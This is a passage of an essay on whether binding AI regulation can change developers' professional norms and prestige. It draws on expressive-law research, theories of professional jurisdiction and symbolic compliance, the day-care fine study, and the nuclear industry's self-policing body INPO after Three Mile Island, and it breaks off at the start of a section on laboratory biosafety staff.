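# How binding regulation shapes professional norms and prestige among AI developers

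## Norms, prestige and the ways a law can change them

Binding regulation can affect a technical occupation in two ways. The more familiar is compulsion, where people run a test or file a report because an authority can fine them if they don't. Regulation can also change the occupation's norms, though this is slower and harder to see. Over some years, people may come to treat the test as part of doing the job properly, think less of colleagues who skip it, and give the specialists who run it a say in what the organisation builds. Or they may continue to see the test as a chore for somebody else.

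The European Union, China and California now have binding rules for companies that develop AI systems, but regulators see very little of the daily work in which engineers decide how hard to test a model, what to write down and when to raise a concern. If regulation is to change those decisions, it will have to do so largely by changing what engineers expect of one another and whom they admire. Sociologists, economists and legal scholars have debated for decades whether law can do that, usually with older occupations or everyday behaviour in mind.

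A regulation is binding if a public authority can penalise those who break it. A city's food hygiene code is binding because an inspector can close the kitchen, but a restaurant's promise to buy local vegetables is not.

A professional norm is a practice that members of an occupation expect of one another, whether or not anyone enforces it, and they disapprove of colleagues who skip it. Electricians, for example, expect one another to label the circuits in a fuse box. The customer may never complain about blank labels, but the next electrician to open the box will think less of the work.

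Prestige is respect from peers, and it shows in hiring, pay, promotion, awards and whose advice people follow. Sandefur's study of lawyers, *Work and honor in the law*, compares two theories of what earns it. One is that lawyers look up to colleagues who serve powerful clients, and the other is that they look up to colleagues whose work stays close to the profession's core of abstract knowledge. If the first theory also holds for AI developers, a law that gives a regulator power over their company might raise the prestige of the people who deal with the regulator. Those people could become indispensable and still rank well below the researchers if the second theory is right.

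In the sociology of professions, jurisdiction is an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work. For example, a pharmacist may dispense prescription drugs but a cashier in the same shop may not.

### What people learn from a law

Some scholars hold that people take a law as evidence of what others expect. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, distinguished law's function of "making statements" from its function of controlling behaviour directly, and asked how lawmakers might use such statements to change norms. An expressive effect, in this sense, is a change in what people think is right or expected that comes from a law's existence rather than its penalties.

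Sunstein's *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996) offers one reason a statement can be enough to change a norm. People often follow norms to which they feel little allegiance, so an established practice can be more fragile than it looks. Once somebody challenges it and a few others join in, the rest may follow quickly. The economist Robert Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998), argued that a law can set off this kind of shift without changing anybody's values. For example, most engineers in an office might want more testing before a release, but each assumes that the others would find it fussy. If a statute then requires testing, they all learn at once that asking for it is respectable, which makes it much easier to act on the preference they already had.

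The legal scholar Richard McAdams identified two mechanisms that lead people to obey the law, which the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* summarises from a lecture. The first is coordination. A driver obeys a one-way sign even when no police are around, because other drivers have seen the same sign and going the wrong way risks a head-on collision. The second is information. A new smoking ban may reveal that disapproval of smoking has grown, and that lawmakers now believe smoke does more harm than people had thought. Non-smokers become more willing to object, smokers come to expect objections, and some of them put out their cigarettes. McAdams acknowledged that coordination works only when both sides dislike confrontation, and some people are happy to have a shouting match.

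The prediction is that a profession's norms will shift soon after the law appears, even where penalties are small, and will shift most where practitioners had been unsure what their peers thought.

Not everyone believes this happens much. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *The Force of Law* (2015) that people mostly do what they want, or what they think right, unless some external force stops them. He counted even the fear of a neighbour's disapproval as coercion that the state has in effect outsourced. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, replied that this definition is so broad that it makes all of social life coercive. But Nadler conceded that coercion explains an important class of cases. A physician who firmly believes in a dying patient's right to assistance, but withholds it because a statute forbids it, is almost certainly responding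 to the threat of punishment. Law can more easily influence people by other means when they hold no strong view, like the owner of a small business who just wants to know which form to file.

AI developers are in both positions, depending on the issue. Few probably have deep convictions about the format of an incident report, but many have convictions about whether their field should slow down or whether companies should publish their models.

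Nadler argues more broadly that people usually take in a law through the groups they belong to, and the group's reaction shapes their own. This is probably the most useful amendment for anyone studying a profession. An engineer who hears about a new testing rule will want to know what respected engineers think of it. The rule can quickly become a norm if they find it sensible, but if they laugh at it, it may become normal to mock it.

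Posner, in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, observed that game-theoretic models of norms seemed able to explain too much. Such models can easily show that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour, but it is much harder to show with them that rational people will in fact cooperate, so the theory needs measurements.

### Whether the norm came first

One sceptical view is that law mostly ratifies existing norms. Legislators write down what respectable practitioners already do and require everyone else to do it. Some scholars go further and argue that a law works only to the extent that it matches the moral intuitions of the people it governs. Consistent with this, Nadler reports that people often do not know the relevant rule and assume that the law is whatever they think it ought to be. In copyright, where ordinary norms strongly favour copying, strict enforcement may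 encourage more people to ignore the law by showing them how many others already do.

If this is right, the practice should be common among leading practitioners before the statute passes and should change little when it takes effect. A law that runs against the occupation's own views should lead to evasion. In AI, several companies had published safety frameworks (documents on how they will test for severe risks) before any statute required one. But that order of events alone is weak evidence, because companies also adopt practices when they expect a law.

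The deeper difficulty is that law and norms change together, often because something else is changing both. For example, news that smoking causes cancer can change both social norms and laws about smoking in the same decade. Anyone who compares attitudes before and after a smoking ban will then credit the ban with some of the change that the news caused.

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by studying laws that set numerical limits. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.079% is practically as dangerous as one at 0.081%, and nobody would intuitively see a moral difference between them if the legal limit were not 0.08%. If people judge the second driver much more harshly, the law must be causing the difference.

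The published study covers 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. The working-paper version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), describes the main British experiment, which had 1,248 participants in one student sample and two samples of the general population. Each participant judged fifteen short scenarios. Five involved a legal threshold, and the other ten disguised the study's purpose. Participants saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody directly compared the legal version with the illegal one. The person in the scenario always knew the threshold and which side of it they were on.

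In two of the samples, participants rated the behaviour on a four-point scale from very socially appropriate to very socially inappropriate, and stood to win £30 if their rating matched the one most others chose. This gave them a reason to report the prevailing norm instead of a private opinion, but they might also have matched one another by calling everything legal appropriate. To prevent this in the third sample, the researchers first asked one group for personal opinions, with no reward for any particular answer, and then paid a second group for guessing what the first had said.

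Ratings fell at the legal line by the following amounts, on a scale from −1 (bottom) to +1 (top). The ranges cover the different samples and methods.

| Scenario | Just legal | Just illegal | Drop in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €100 under the limit | €100 over the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
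| Drink driving | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

A drop of 1 is half the scale, a large change for a two-month difference in age. The researchers also tested thresholds with no legal meaning as a placebo and found no similar drop. The effect was weaker for drink driving and speeding, and among students the speeding result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) found the effect again with about 4,000 people in Florida and Texas, in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*. It hardly varied with the race or gender of the people in the scenarios. Only one of the twelve scenarios, on illegal gun ownership, showed a significant difference.

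Lane and colleagues explain the jump with a model of reputation. Suppose that an action brings a gain *t* and does harm *o* to others, and that each person feels a cost *θ* × *o*, where *θ* measures how much that person cares about others. Leaving reputation aside, people act when *t* is larger than *θ* × *o*. For example, suppose the gain is 10 and the harm is 5, so everyone with *θ* below 2 acts. If a law adds an expected penalty of 4, the net gain falls to 6 and only people with *θ* below 1.2 act. If *θ* is spread evenly from zero upwards, the average *θ* of those who act drops from 1 to 0.6. The action does the same harm as before, but onlookers can now infer that the people who do it care less about others on average. The full model also includes people's concern for what onlookers think and a criminal record through which strangers can learn of the offence, both of which add to the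 stigma of breaking the law.

Under this version of the theory, a law should shift a norm less, or not at all, if the authorities tolerate breaches, if people can break the rule by accident, or if nobody can measure breaches accurately. Lane and colleagues think this is why speeding and drink driving gave weaker results.

The experiment is strong evidence against pure ratification, because no earlier norm could have singled out the exact point where the legislature drew its line. It does not show that law created the broader norm, because the method detects only the extra step at the threshold. Disapproval of selling alcohol to children may well be older than any licensing statute.

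A skilled profession differs considerably from the setting of that study. The participants were laypeople who judged strangers, on paper, for conduct that everybody understands. Engineers judge colleagues on work they know from the inside, and may feel entitled to decide for themselves whether a legal line makes sense. The study also measured opinions about behaviour, not behaviour itself. Still, the model's conditions are easy enough to apply to engineering. Under them, a duty to take "appropriate" precautions is about the worst case for an expressive effect, because an engineer could breach it without realising and no outsider can readily check compliance.

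### Control over work

The accounts so far concern what a person believes about other people's opinions. The sociologist Andrew Abbott started instead from the work that professions do. In the 1986 article *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, he argued that earlier studies had looked at how professions organise themselves and had ignored the control of work. In his view, competition for work between professions is the determining fact in their history. *The System of Professions*, his 1988 book, extended the argument to occupations from law to the information professions.

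The contests can last a long time. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) cites one that Abbott covers at length, between psychiatrists and social workers over the right to treat the mentally ill. An occupation can also lose an area of work because it doesn't want it. A later essay on Abbott's book, also called *The system of professions*, gives the example of user experience design, which computer scientists ignored and schools of information science then began to teach.

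Abbott distinguished three places where an occupation can claim control of a task: the legal system, public opinion and the workplace. A statute that reserves a task for one occupation makes it hard for rivals to take over. In the workplace, however, the boundaries between occupations blur because people under pressure hand tasks to whoever is competent and nearby. An AI law might require a safety officer to sign every release, but the officer might still approve whatever the engineering team has already decided.

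*The Evolution of Professionalism as a Mode of Regulation* (Kirkpatrick, Aulakh and Muzio, 2023) describes how far such control can go. Practitioners form an association with a code of ethics. They may then set up voluntary certification, which steers jobs towards certificate holders without excluding everyone else. Licensing goes furthest, because the state excludes the unlicensed and gives the occupation something close to a legal monopoly. This kind of control covers who may enter the occupation and how members behave once they are in. Control over behaviour connects jurisdiction to norms, since an occupation that disciplines its own members also decides what counts as competent work.

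On Abbott's account, a regulation changes a group's standing when it makes that group's approval necessary. The group can then be expected to gain numbers, pay and influence, its idea of good practice to spread to the people who need its approval, and neighbouring occupations to fight back. A law that imposes duties on a company as a whole, but lets the company choose who carries them out, does not raise any occupation's standing in this way.

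Critics of licensing accept much of the mechanism but object to the result. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trace the objection to Milton Friedman and other economists, who argued that a licence mainly protects incumbents from competition and lets them charge more. They also point out that self-regulation does not guarantee high standards even in medicine. A rise in an occupation's pay after a law passes is therefore good evidence that jurisdiction moved, but it does little to show that anyone's work improved.

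### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a less optimistic account of how organisations respond to a new law. *Working Law* (2016) examines American civil rights legislation, especially the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment but said little about what employers must do to comply. Employers needed evidence of compliance, so personnel managers and lawyers created anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. These spread from firm to firm as marks of a well-run company. In the process, managers restated legal ideals in management terms, so a complaint about discrimination could be treated as a case of poor communication between two employees.

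Judges then saw the same structures in one company after another and began to take their presence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had taken reasonable care, usually proved by a complaints procedure, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use that procedure. Edelman called this sequence legal endogeneity, meaning that the practices of regulated organisations come to define what courts and regulators accept as compliance. The result may be symbolic compliance, in which organisations have the offices, documents and procedures that a law calls for, but the work these are meant to govern does not change.

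Edelman's theory predicts that when a law imposes vague duties, organizations quickly add documents and compliance staff (employees who interpret legal duties and see that others meet them), and regulators then borrow their standard from industry. The theory leaves open whether the core work changes, and nobody involved has a strong reason to find out. Edelman did not claim that every compliance office is a sham, and some plainly help people.

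The European Union's AI Act is vague in the way that starts this process. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe its requirements at three levels: legislators set binding but general obligations, standards and official guidance spell these out for particular technologies, and developers turn those details into software requirements and tests. A developer that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to conform with the Act. Much of the law's practical meaning therefore depends on what companies, standards bodies and regulators work out among themselves.

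Deckenbrunnen and colleagues regard this uncertainty as healthy, within reason, because it leaves room for regulators to learn from practice. Nobody could have written precise tests in advance for systems whose behaviour their own makers did not foresee. They worry more about fixing the rules too early. Edelman's readers will recognise the same process and worry about whom regulators are learning from. The disagreement is about whether anyone checks results independently of the companies that produce the evidence. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* is a conceptual paper with no measurements of such checks, so for now the American civil rights experience is the better guide to what can go wrong.

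### Penalties that become prices

Individuals, like organisations, can comply with a rule without caring about its purpose. Many people act decently out of consideration or pride in their work, and a penalty may weaken that motive by making the act look like a transaction. If this effect, called crowding out, occurs, a modest penalty will make conduct worse or reduce it to the bare minimum, and removing the penalty will not restore the original motive.

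*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known test. The researchers studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, for delays of ten minutes or more. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres carried on as before. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting late arrivals until week twenty.

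The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 in the four weeks after it was removed. Over the same periods, the average in the four comparison centres fell from 10 to about 9 and then about 8.

Most people who cite Gneezy and Rustichini's study take it as proof of crowding out. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, gives the usual reading, that the fine turned extra care into a commodity. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves offered two explanations and could not decide between them. The first involves no moral motive. The contract did not specify what happened to latecomers, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the exclusion of their child. They learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels, and they still knew that after it was removed. In the second explanation, which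 is about norms, parents had seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse, and the fine led them to see the extra care as a service with a price. This explanation also needs the assumption "Once a commodity, always a commodity," as Gneezy and Rustichini put it, to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed.

Another of their experiments gives the second explanation some support. Students answered fifty IQ test questions for a flat fee. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered only the fee.

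Either explanation could apply to a company that builds AI. Managers can use a published schedule of modest fines to work out the most they stand to lose, which may be less than they had feared. Staff who tested carefully because they thought it was right may start to see testing as a cost the firm can choose whether to pay. But the parents were customers, and as far as anyone knows they lost no standing among other parents by being late, whereas an engineer who cuts corners may lose the respect of people whose opinion decides the next job. The parents also paid the fines themselves, while a fine on a company may never affect the engineer who cut corners.

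The effect of a fine also depends on its size. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, and they mention American centres that charge steeply for it and, from casual observation, have few late parents. Their study of ten day-care centres over twenty weeks cannot show how large a fine must be before it starts to deter parents or anyone else.

Resentment of a law can have a similar effect. Nadler describes an experiment in which people who read newspaper articles about unjust laws later reported more willingness to break the law in general, for instance by taking office supplies, than people who read about just laws. Members of an occupation who think its regulation is foolish might also become less scrupulous about other rules.

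### Telling the accounts apart

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same law. A statute might codify what the best firms already do, give a new group the power to block a release, and produce a lot of paperwork. It may also get credit for changes it didn't cause, because a disaster or a public campaign often pushes a legislature and a profession in the same direction. The most useful evidence comes from comparing what practitioners did under the law with what they did before it, in places it didn't cover, and after enforcement lapsed.

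With that caution in mind, researchers can tell the accounts apart in practice by asking four questions of either the operators of a nuclear plant or the staff of an AI company.

1. Did the practice become expected without enforcement? The evidence to look for is people who keep it up where no inspector would notice, and who think badly of colleagues who don't. An expressive effect would produce this. Crowding out would produce the opposite, a workforce that does what the rule requires and stops there. If the practice was already expected before the law, ratification is the likelier story.

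2. Who gained the power to approve or stop work? This is Abbott's question. A job title is weak evidence, and so is a signature that nobody has ever withheld. A release that somebody actually delayed, over the objections of the people who wanted to ship it, is much better.

3. Did hiring, pay, promotion or awards shift? Prestige leaves traces in all of them, though they can point in different directions. A company may hire many compliance staff at good salaries while its engineers go on admiring, and promoting, somebody else.

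4. Did the work change, or only the paperwork? Edelman's theory makes this the hardest of the four to answer, because the documents that a company keeps to prove compliance are usually the easiest evidence to obtain. Surveys, which supply part of the evidence on privacy law, record what people report about their work. An answer needs some sign from the work itself, such as a design that engineers altered or an accident rate that fell.

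## Nuclear operators after the Three Mile Island accident

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but the public lost much of its trust in the industry. Utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactors they had planned or started to build, more than the 70 then in operation.

Before the end of 1979, the companies that ran US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members' plants and grades them. INPO has no legal power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can fine an operator or shut a plant. Because both have overseen the plants ever since, it is hard to tell how much of the change in operators' habits came from the law.

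The fullest account is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' predicament after 1979, when a bad accident at any one plant could have put them all out of business. INPO did not help with the book. Rees got INPO's documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that must answer freedom-of-information requests because the federal government owns it. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew heavily on the book when it examined whether oil companies could copy INPO. So did Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper on worker safety for a federal panel on nuclear policy.

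According to Rees, utilities before the accident ran reactors much as they ran coal plants, with a "fossil fuel mentality" that underrated the danger. Managers gave orders but got little loyalty, and each utility kept to itself. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but warned that meeting them "does not guarantee safety" and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. By the time the commission reported in October 1979, the utilities had incorporated INPO. Rees writes that they did so partly to escape tighter regulation by the NRC. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, as its first head.

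### From inspection to grade

INPO inspects each site about every two years. In 2010 it covered 66 sites, with 104 reactors belonging to 26 utilities. Each inspection team has about 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent INPO inspectors, another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are working nuclear staff who join for that one inspection and cannot come from the utility under review.

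The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where its members review maintenance, engineering and training and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. They then take a week to write up their findings, and may need another to go through them with INPO's president. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its reports are not checklists. The plant must answer each criticism with a plan. If a lesson seems useful elsewhere, INPO removes the plant's name and posts the lesson on a private website for the whole industry.

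INPO also grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. The oil spill commission found that about 40% of sites received a 1, 40% to 50% a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO cannot legally close a plant, but in practice a 5 leads to a shutdown.

INPO added the grades later. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive in 2010, told the oil spill commission that some members had ignored INPO's findings during its first five years, according to testimony reprinted by Stoneturn Consultants. At that time, INPO sent every inspection report to the whole industry. In 1985, a group of senior utility executives reviewed INPO's work and recommended blunter reports and numerical ratings. INPO adopted both and began sending each full report only to the inspected utility. Ellis thought plant staff talked more freely as a result.

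The industry rejected only one of the executives' recommendations, which was to publicly name the best and worst plants. INPO fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its assessments private, and won in 1993. Stoneturn Consultants thought publication would make INPO stronger, and suggested that the utilities release the findings themselves.

### Answering to other chief executives

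INPO reveals the grades at a conference, usually in November. Its president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and reads out every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulates only the plants that earned a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared this to winning an Academy Award. Stoneturn Consultants, following Rees, describe the arrangement as "management by embarrassment".

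INPO formally grades the plant, but the chief executive has to answer for the grade in front of 25 other chief executives whose own companies would suffer from an accident. The late parents in Haifa did not have to answer to their peers. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, told the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

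Utilities also have a financial reason to belong to INPO and earn good ratings. They insure their nuclear plants against damage on site through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly. The insurer is allowed to see INPO's ratings and charges lower premiums to sites with good ones. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left would have to show that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. By the time of the oil spill inquiry, no utility had tried to leave.

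INPO established its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988. People in the industry took the episode as proof of INPO's clout, even though INPO had been complaining for years and the executives lost their jobs only after a federal agency had closed the plant.

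### Whether the culture came before the regulation

INPO has recently become an example in arguments about AI. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes tax credits, government purchasing and prizes to encourage AI safety while mandates have little political support in Washington. Arguing partly that safety culture "can precede safety regulation", Arbel cites INPO as having instilled professional norms before regulators codified them.

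On safety culture in the narrow sense, the industry was ahead of the law. The NRC mostly checked whether operators met the conditions of their licences, while INPO evaluated how well managers did their jobs, which no regulation covered. As late as 2004, when a senator asked why the NRC had no rule on safety culture, its chairman, Nils Diaz, replied that such a rule would draw the agency into managing the plants. INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* that November. The NRC later adopted a policy statement on safety culture, but policy statements are not binding.

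However, the operators that founded INPO were already regulated, and each needed a federal licence to build and run its reactors. They acted partly because they feared that the NRC would tighten its rules, and at Peach Bottom an NRC order followed INPO's criticism. The NRC also requires operators to insure against damage on site. The companies could threaten one another with embarrassment and higher premiums, but only the NRC could take away the right to operate. The chief executives at the private meeting know that INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

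INPO also influences the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has accepted some INPO programmes as a satisfactory way to meet its requirements. This is close to what Edelman called legal endogeneity. INPO also contributed a section to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the US government's official account of its nuclear safety, published in May 2026.

Some critics think the NRC was too weak to deserve much credit. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) takes its title from an NRC official, who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If this was fair, peer pressure must have influenced operators more than the formal arrangements suggest. But a regulator can be timid about individual rules and still frighten companies with its power to shut down their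 plants. The NRC used that power at Peach Bottom within a year or so of the official's complaint.

INPO shows that an industry can build norms that go well beyond what the law requires. It provides very little evidence about whether an industry without a licensing regulator would do the same, because American nuclear power has always had one.

### Better numbers and a corroded reactor

Performance improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s, according to Ellis's testimony, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running constantly at full power, and it shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010, the typical plant produced more than 91% and had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level.

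These figures can't show how much INPO achieved, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC regulated all of them throughout. Utilities also hired many managers from the nuclear navy, who brought strict habits with them. A plant also earns more money when it runs more of the time, so its owner has a reason to improve output even if no one is grading it.

Low injury and illness rates also do not rule out a catastrophe, because preventing falls and burns is a different job from preventing a blowout or a meltdown. Stoneturn Consultants reported that nuclear workers had injury and illness rates a quarter to a fifth of those in fossil-fuel plants. But the oil spill commission pointed out that BP had cut injuries and illnesses by 75% since 1999 and still had several major accidents.

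In 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was found to have a hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel, eaten away by leaking boric acid. Only a thin inner lining was left to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The NRC, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal agencies for Congress) and the plant's operator each concluded that the damage could have been prevented if the plant and the NRC had followed established procedures. More than twenty years of INPO inspections had not prevented it either.

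Davis-Besse is a problem for admirers of self-regulation and equally for anyone who thinks a regulator's presence is enough. The aftermath is more favourable to the law, because the NRC would not let the plant restart until its safety culture had improved, even though no general rule required a good one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the agency with making many plant owners repair poor safety cultures in this way. The group also argues that many of the NRC's own employees do not trust its management and so may hesitate to raise problems.

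### When companies keep their promises

The nuclear industry, with its one self-policing body, is a single case. Short and Toffel (2010) looked for a more general answer in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Some facilities had formally committed to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel tested whether compliance then improved or the commitment remained symbolic, and related the difference to how regulators had treated each facility.

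Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make good use of companies' own sense of what is right, but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

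The finding on threats resembles crowding out, but companies that volunteer without a threat may simply have been keener to begin with. This is hard to rule out because regulators do not choose whom to inspect or threaten at random. The finding on surveillance fits the nuclear case well, since the NRC inspected every operator and all its peers. The finding on poor compliers also fits, because Peach Bottom, the industry's best-known laggard, changed its leadership only after the NRC intervened.

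Electric utilities have also tried self-policing without a regulator behind it. When political opposition blocked federal and state rules on toxic coal ash, the utilities relied on a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority dam in eastern Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority was also running nuclear reactors at the time, overseen by both INPO and the NRC. This is only one accident, and coal ash never frightened the public as radiation does, but it suggests that a utility's habits in one kind of plant do not necessarily spread to another.

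After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies launched a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research by Andrew King and colleagues, who found that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others in related businesses, and that this happened much less after the programme began. But members' safety and environmental performance did not improve as promised. Their shared reputation gave the companies a reason to reassure investors, and they did so without making their plants much safer.

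### What AI companies have in common with the utilities

The oil spill commission doubted that drillers could simply copy INPO, and its reasons apply more strongly to AI. Nuclear plants are fixed in place and use a small number of known designs, so an inspector from one can judge another, and a lesson from one is likely to hold elsewhere. AI companies replace their models every few months, and their methods are trade secrets. INPO relies mainly on visiting teams of engineers from other companies, and at an AI company these rivals would see what it most wants to hide. Like the oil companies, AI chief executives who met to agree on safety standards might also worry about antitrust law.

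AI companies have no jointly owned insurer that all of them need, and in the United States they do not need a licence to train a model. The 2026 White House accord, in which leading companies agreed to outside audits, is voluntary. It is also unclear whether an accident at one AI company would harm the others. Three Mile Island ended reactor projects at utilities that had nothing to do with the accident. A frightening enough AI accident might lead governments to halt everyone's work, but after a lesser one, customers could move to a competitor. Utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so they had much less to gain from a neighbour's trouble.

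The AI industry resembles the nuclear industry mainly in its people. The most advanced AI companies are even fewer than the 26 utilities, so their chief executives would easily fit in one room. Governments struggle to match what AI companies pay experts, and a similar pay gap was one reason nuclear regulators relied on INPO. AI researchers also already compete for status. Arbel notes how hard they pursue conference acceptances and leaderboard places, and suggests a presidential medal and a public ranking for safety work. A medal might well attract people who are already good at safety, but INPO's grades also exposed those who were bad at it to an audience they could not avoid.

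### The four questions

Radiation doses are the best evidence that good practice became expected without enforcement. The legal limit for a worker is 5 rem a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). Stoneturn Consultants reported that, by 2011, no nuclear plant worker had received more than 3 rem in a year for many years, and that only five had exceeded 2 rem in 2008. If operators had cared only about the legal limit, doses would probably have settled closer to it. But Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules also require operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, so the low doses are partly due to the law. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the transcript of a conference session in March, a senior NRC official described plans for "pretty ambitious updates to the oversight process" in response to the industry's long run of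 good performance. These changes may provide a better test, because if inspectors visit less and standards hold, that would show the norm doesn't depend on inspections.

INPO gained the power in practice to stop work, although the law never gave it that power. Ellis testified that on several occasions in its first 15 years, INPO had pressed operators into shutting a plant or delaying a restart until they fixed a safety problem. In Abbott's terms, INPO won a jurisdiction over how managers ran their plants that the NRC did not want for itself. The chief executives made this possible by backing INPO against their own colleagues.

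Prestige also shifted, most visibly at senior levels. Morris told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about some of its coal units. INPO matches industry salaries, so engineers can move into inspection without a pay cut. By 2010, more than 13,000 people from the industry had served on its teams. Ho Nieh, who chaired the NRC in 2026, had spent time at INPO and at a utility. There is much less evidence about the pay or promotion of ordinary plant engineers who were careful about safety.

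Operators changed how they ran their plants. Reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often and workers absorbed much less radiation, improvements that a company cannot achieve just by writing a policy. However, routine performance figures do not show rare failures that develop slowly. At Davis-Besse, procedures that would have caught the corrosion already existed, but people at both the plant and the NRC failed to follow them.

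## Biosafety rules and the standing of laboratory safety staff

In the nuclear industry, chief executives answered to other chief executives. Rules are harder to enforce in university laboratories because the safety staff rank well below the scientists whose work they check. Everyone in a laboratory knows that the professor who runs it wins grants and makes discoveries, while the safety officer who tells the professor's students to keep the door shut works for the administration.

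Biosafety rules for genetic engineering started with the scientists themselves. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists headed by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. The group worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. Researchers kept to the pause although no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The riskier experiments would need isolated rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

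The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, because the penalty was losing it. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, called a halt to the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied the question. In early 1977 the city passed an ordinance that extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, whoever funded it.

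Matching precautions to risk was already a norm among the scientists before the law ratified it. Fear of the law may have helped, since lawyers at Asilomar had warned them about liability for accidents. The rules added supervision. Researchers now needed approval from a committee at their own institution, and Cambridge set up a city committee to oversee the institutions. Later versions of the NIH guidelines also required a biosafety officer wherever people did the more dangerous work.

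*Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that attempts to govern biological research have left out the social side of science, and therefore most of the context in which rules have to work. A few sociologists have studied that context by spending months or years in laboratories.

### Obstacle, threat or ally

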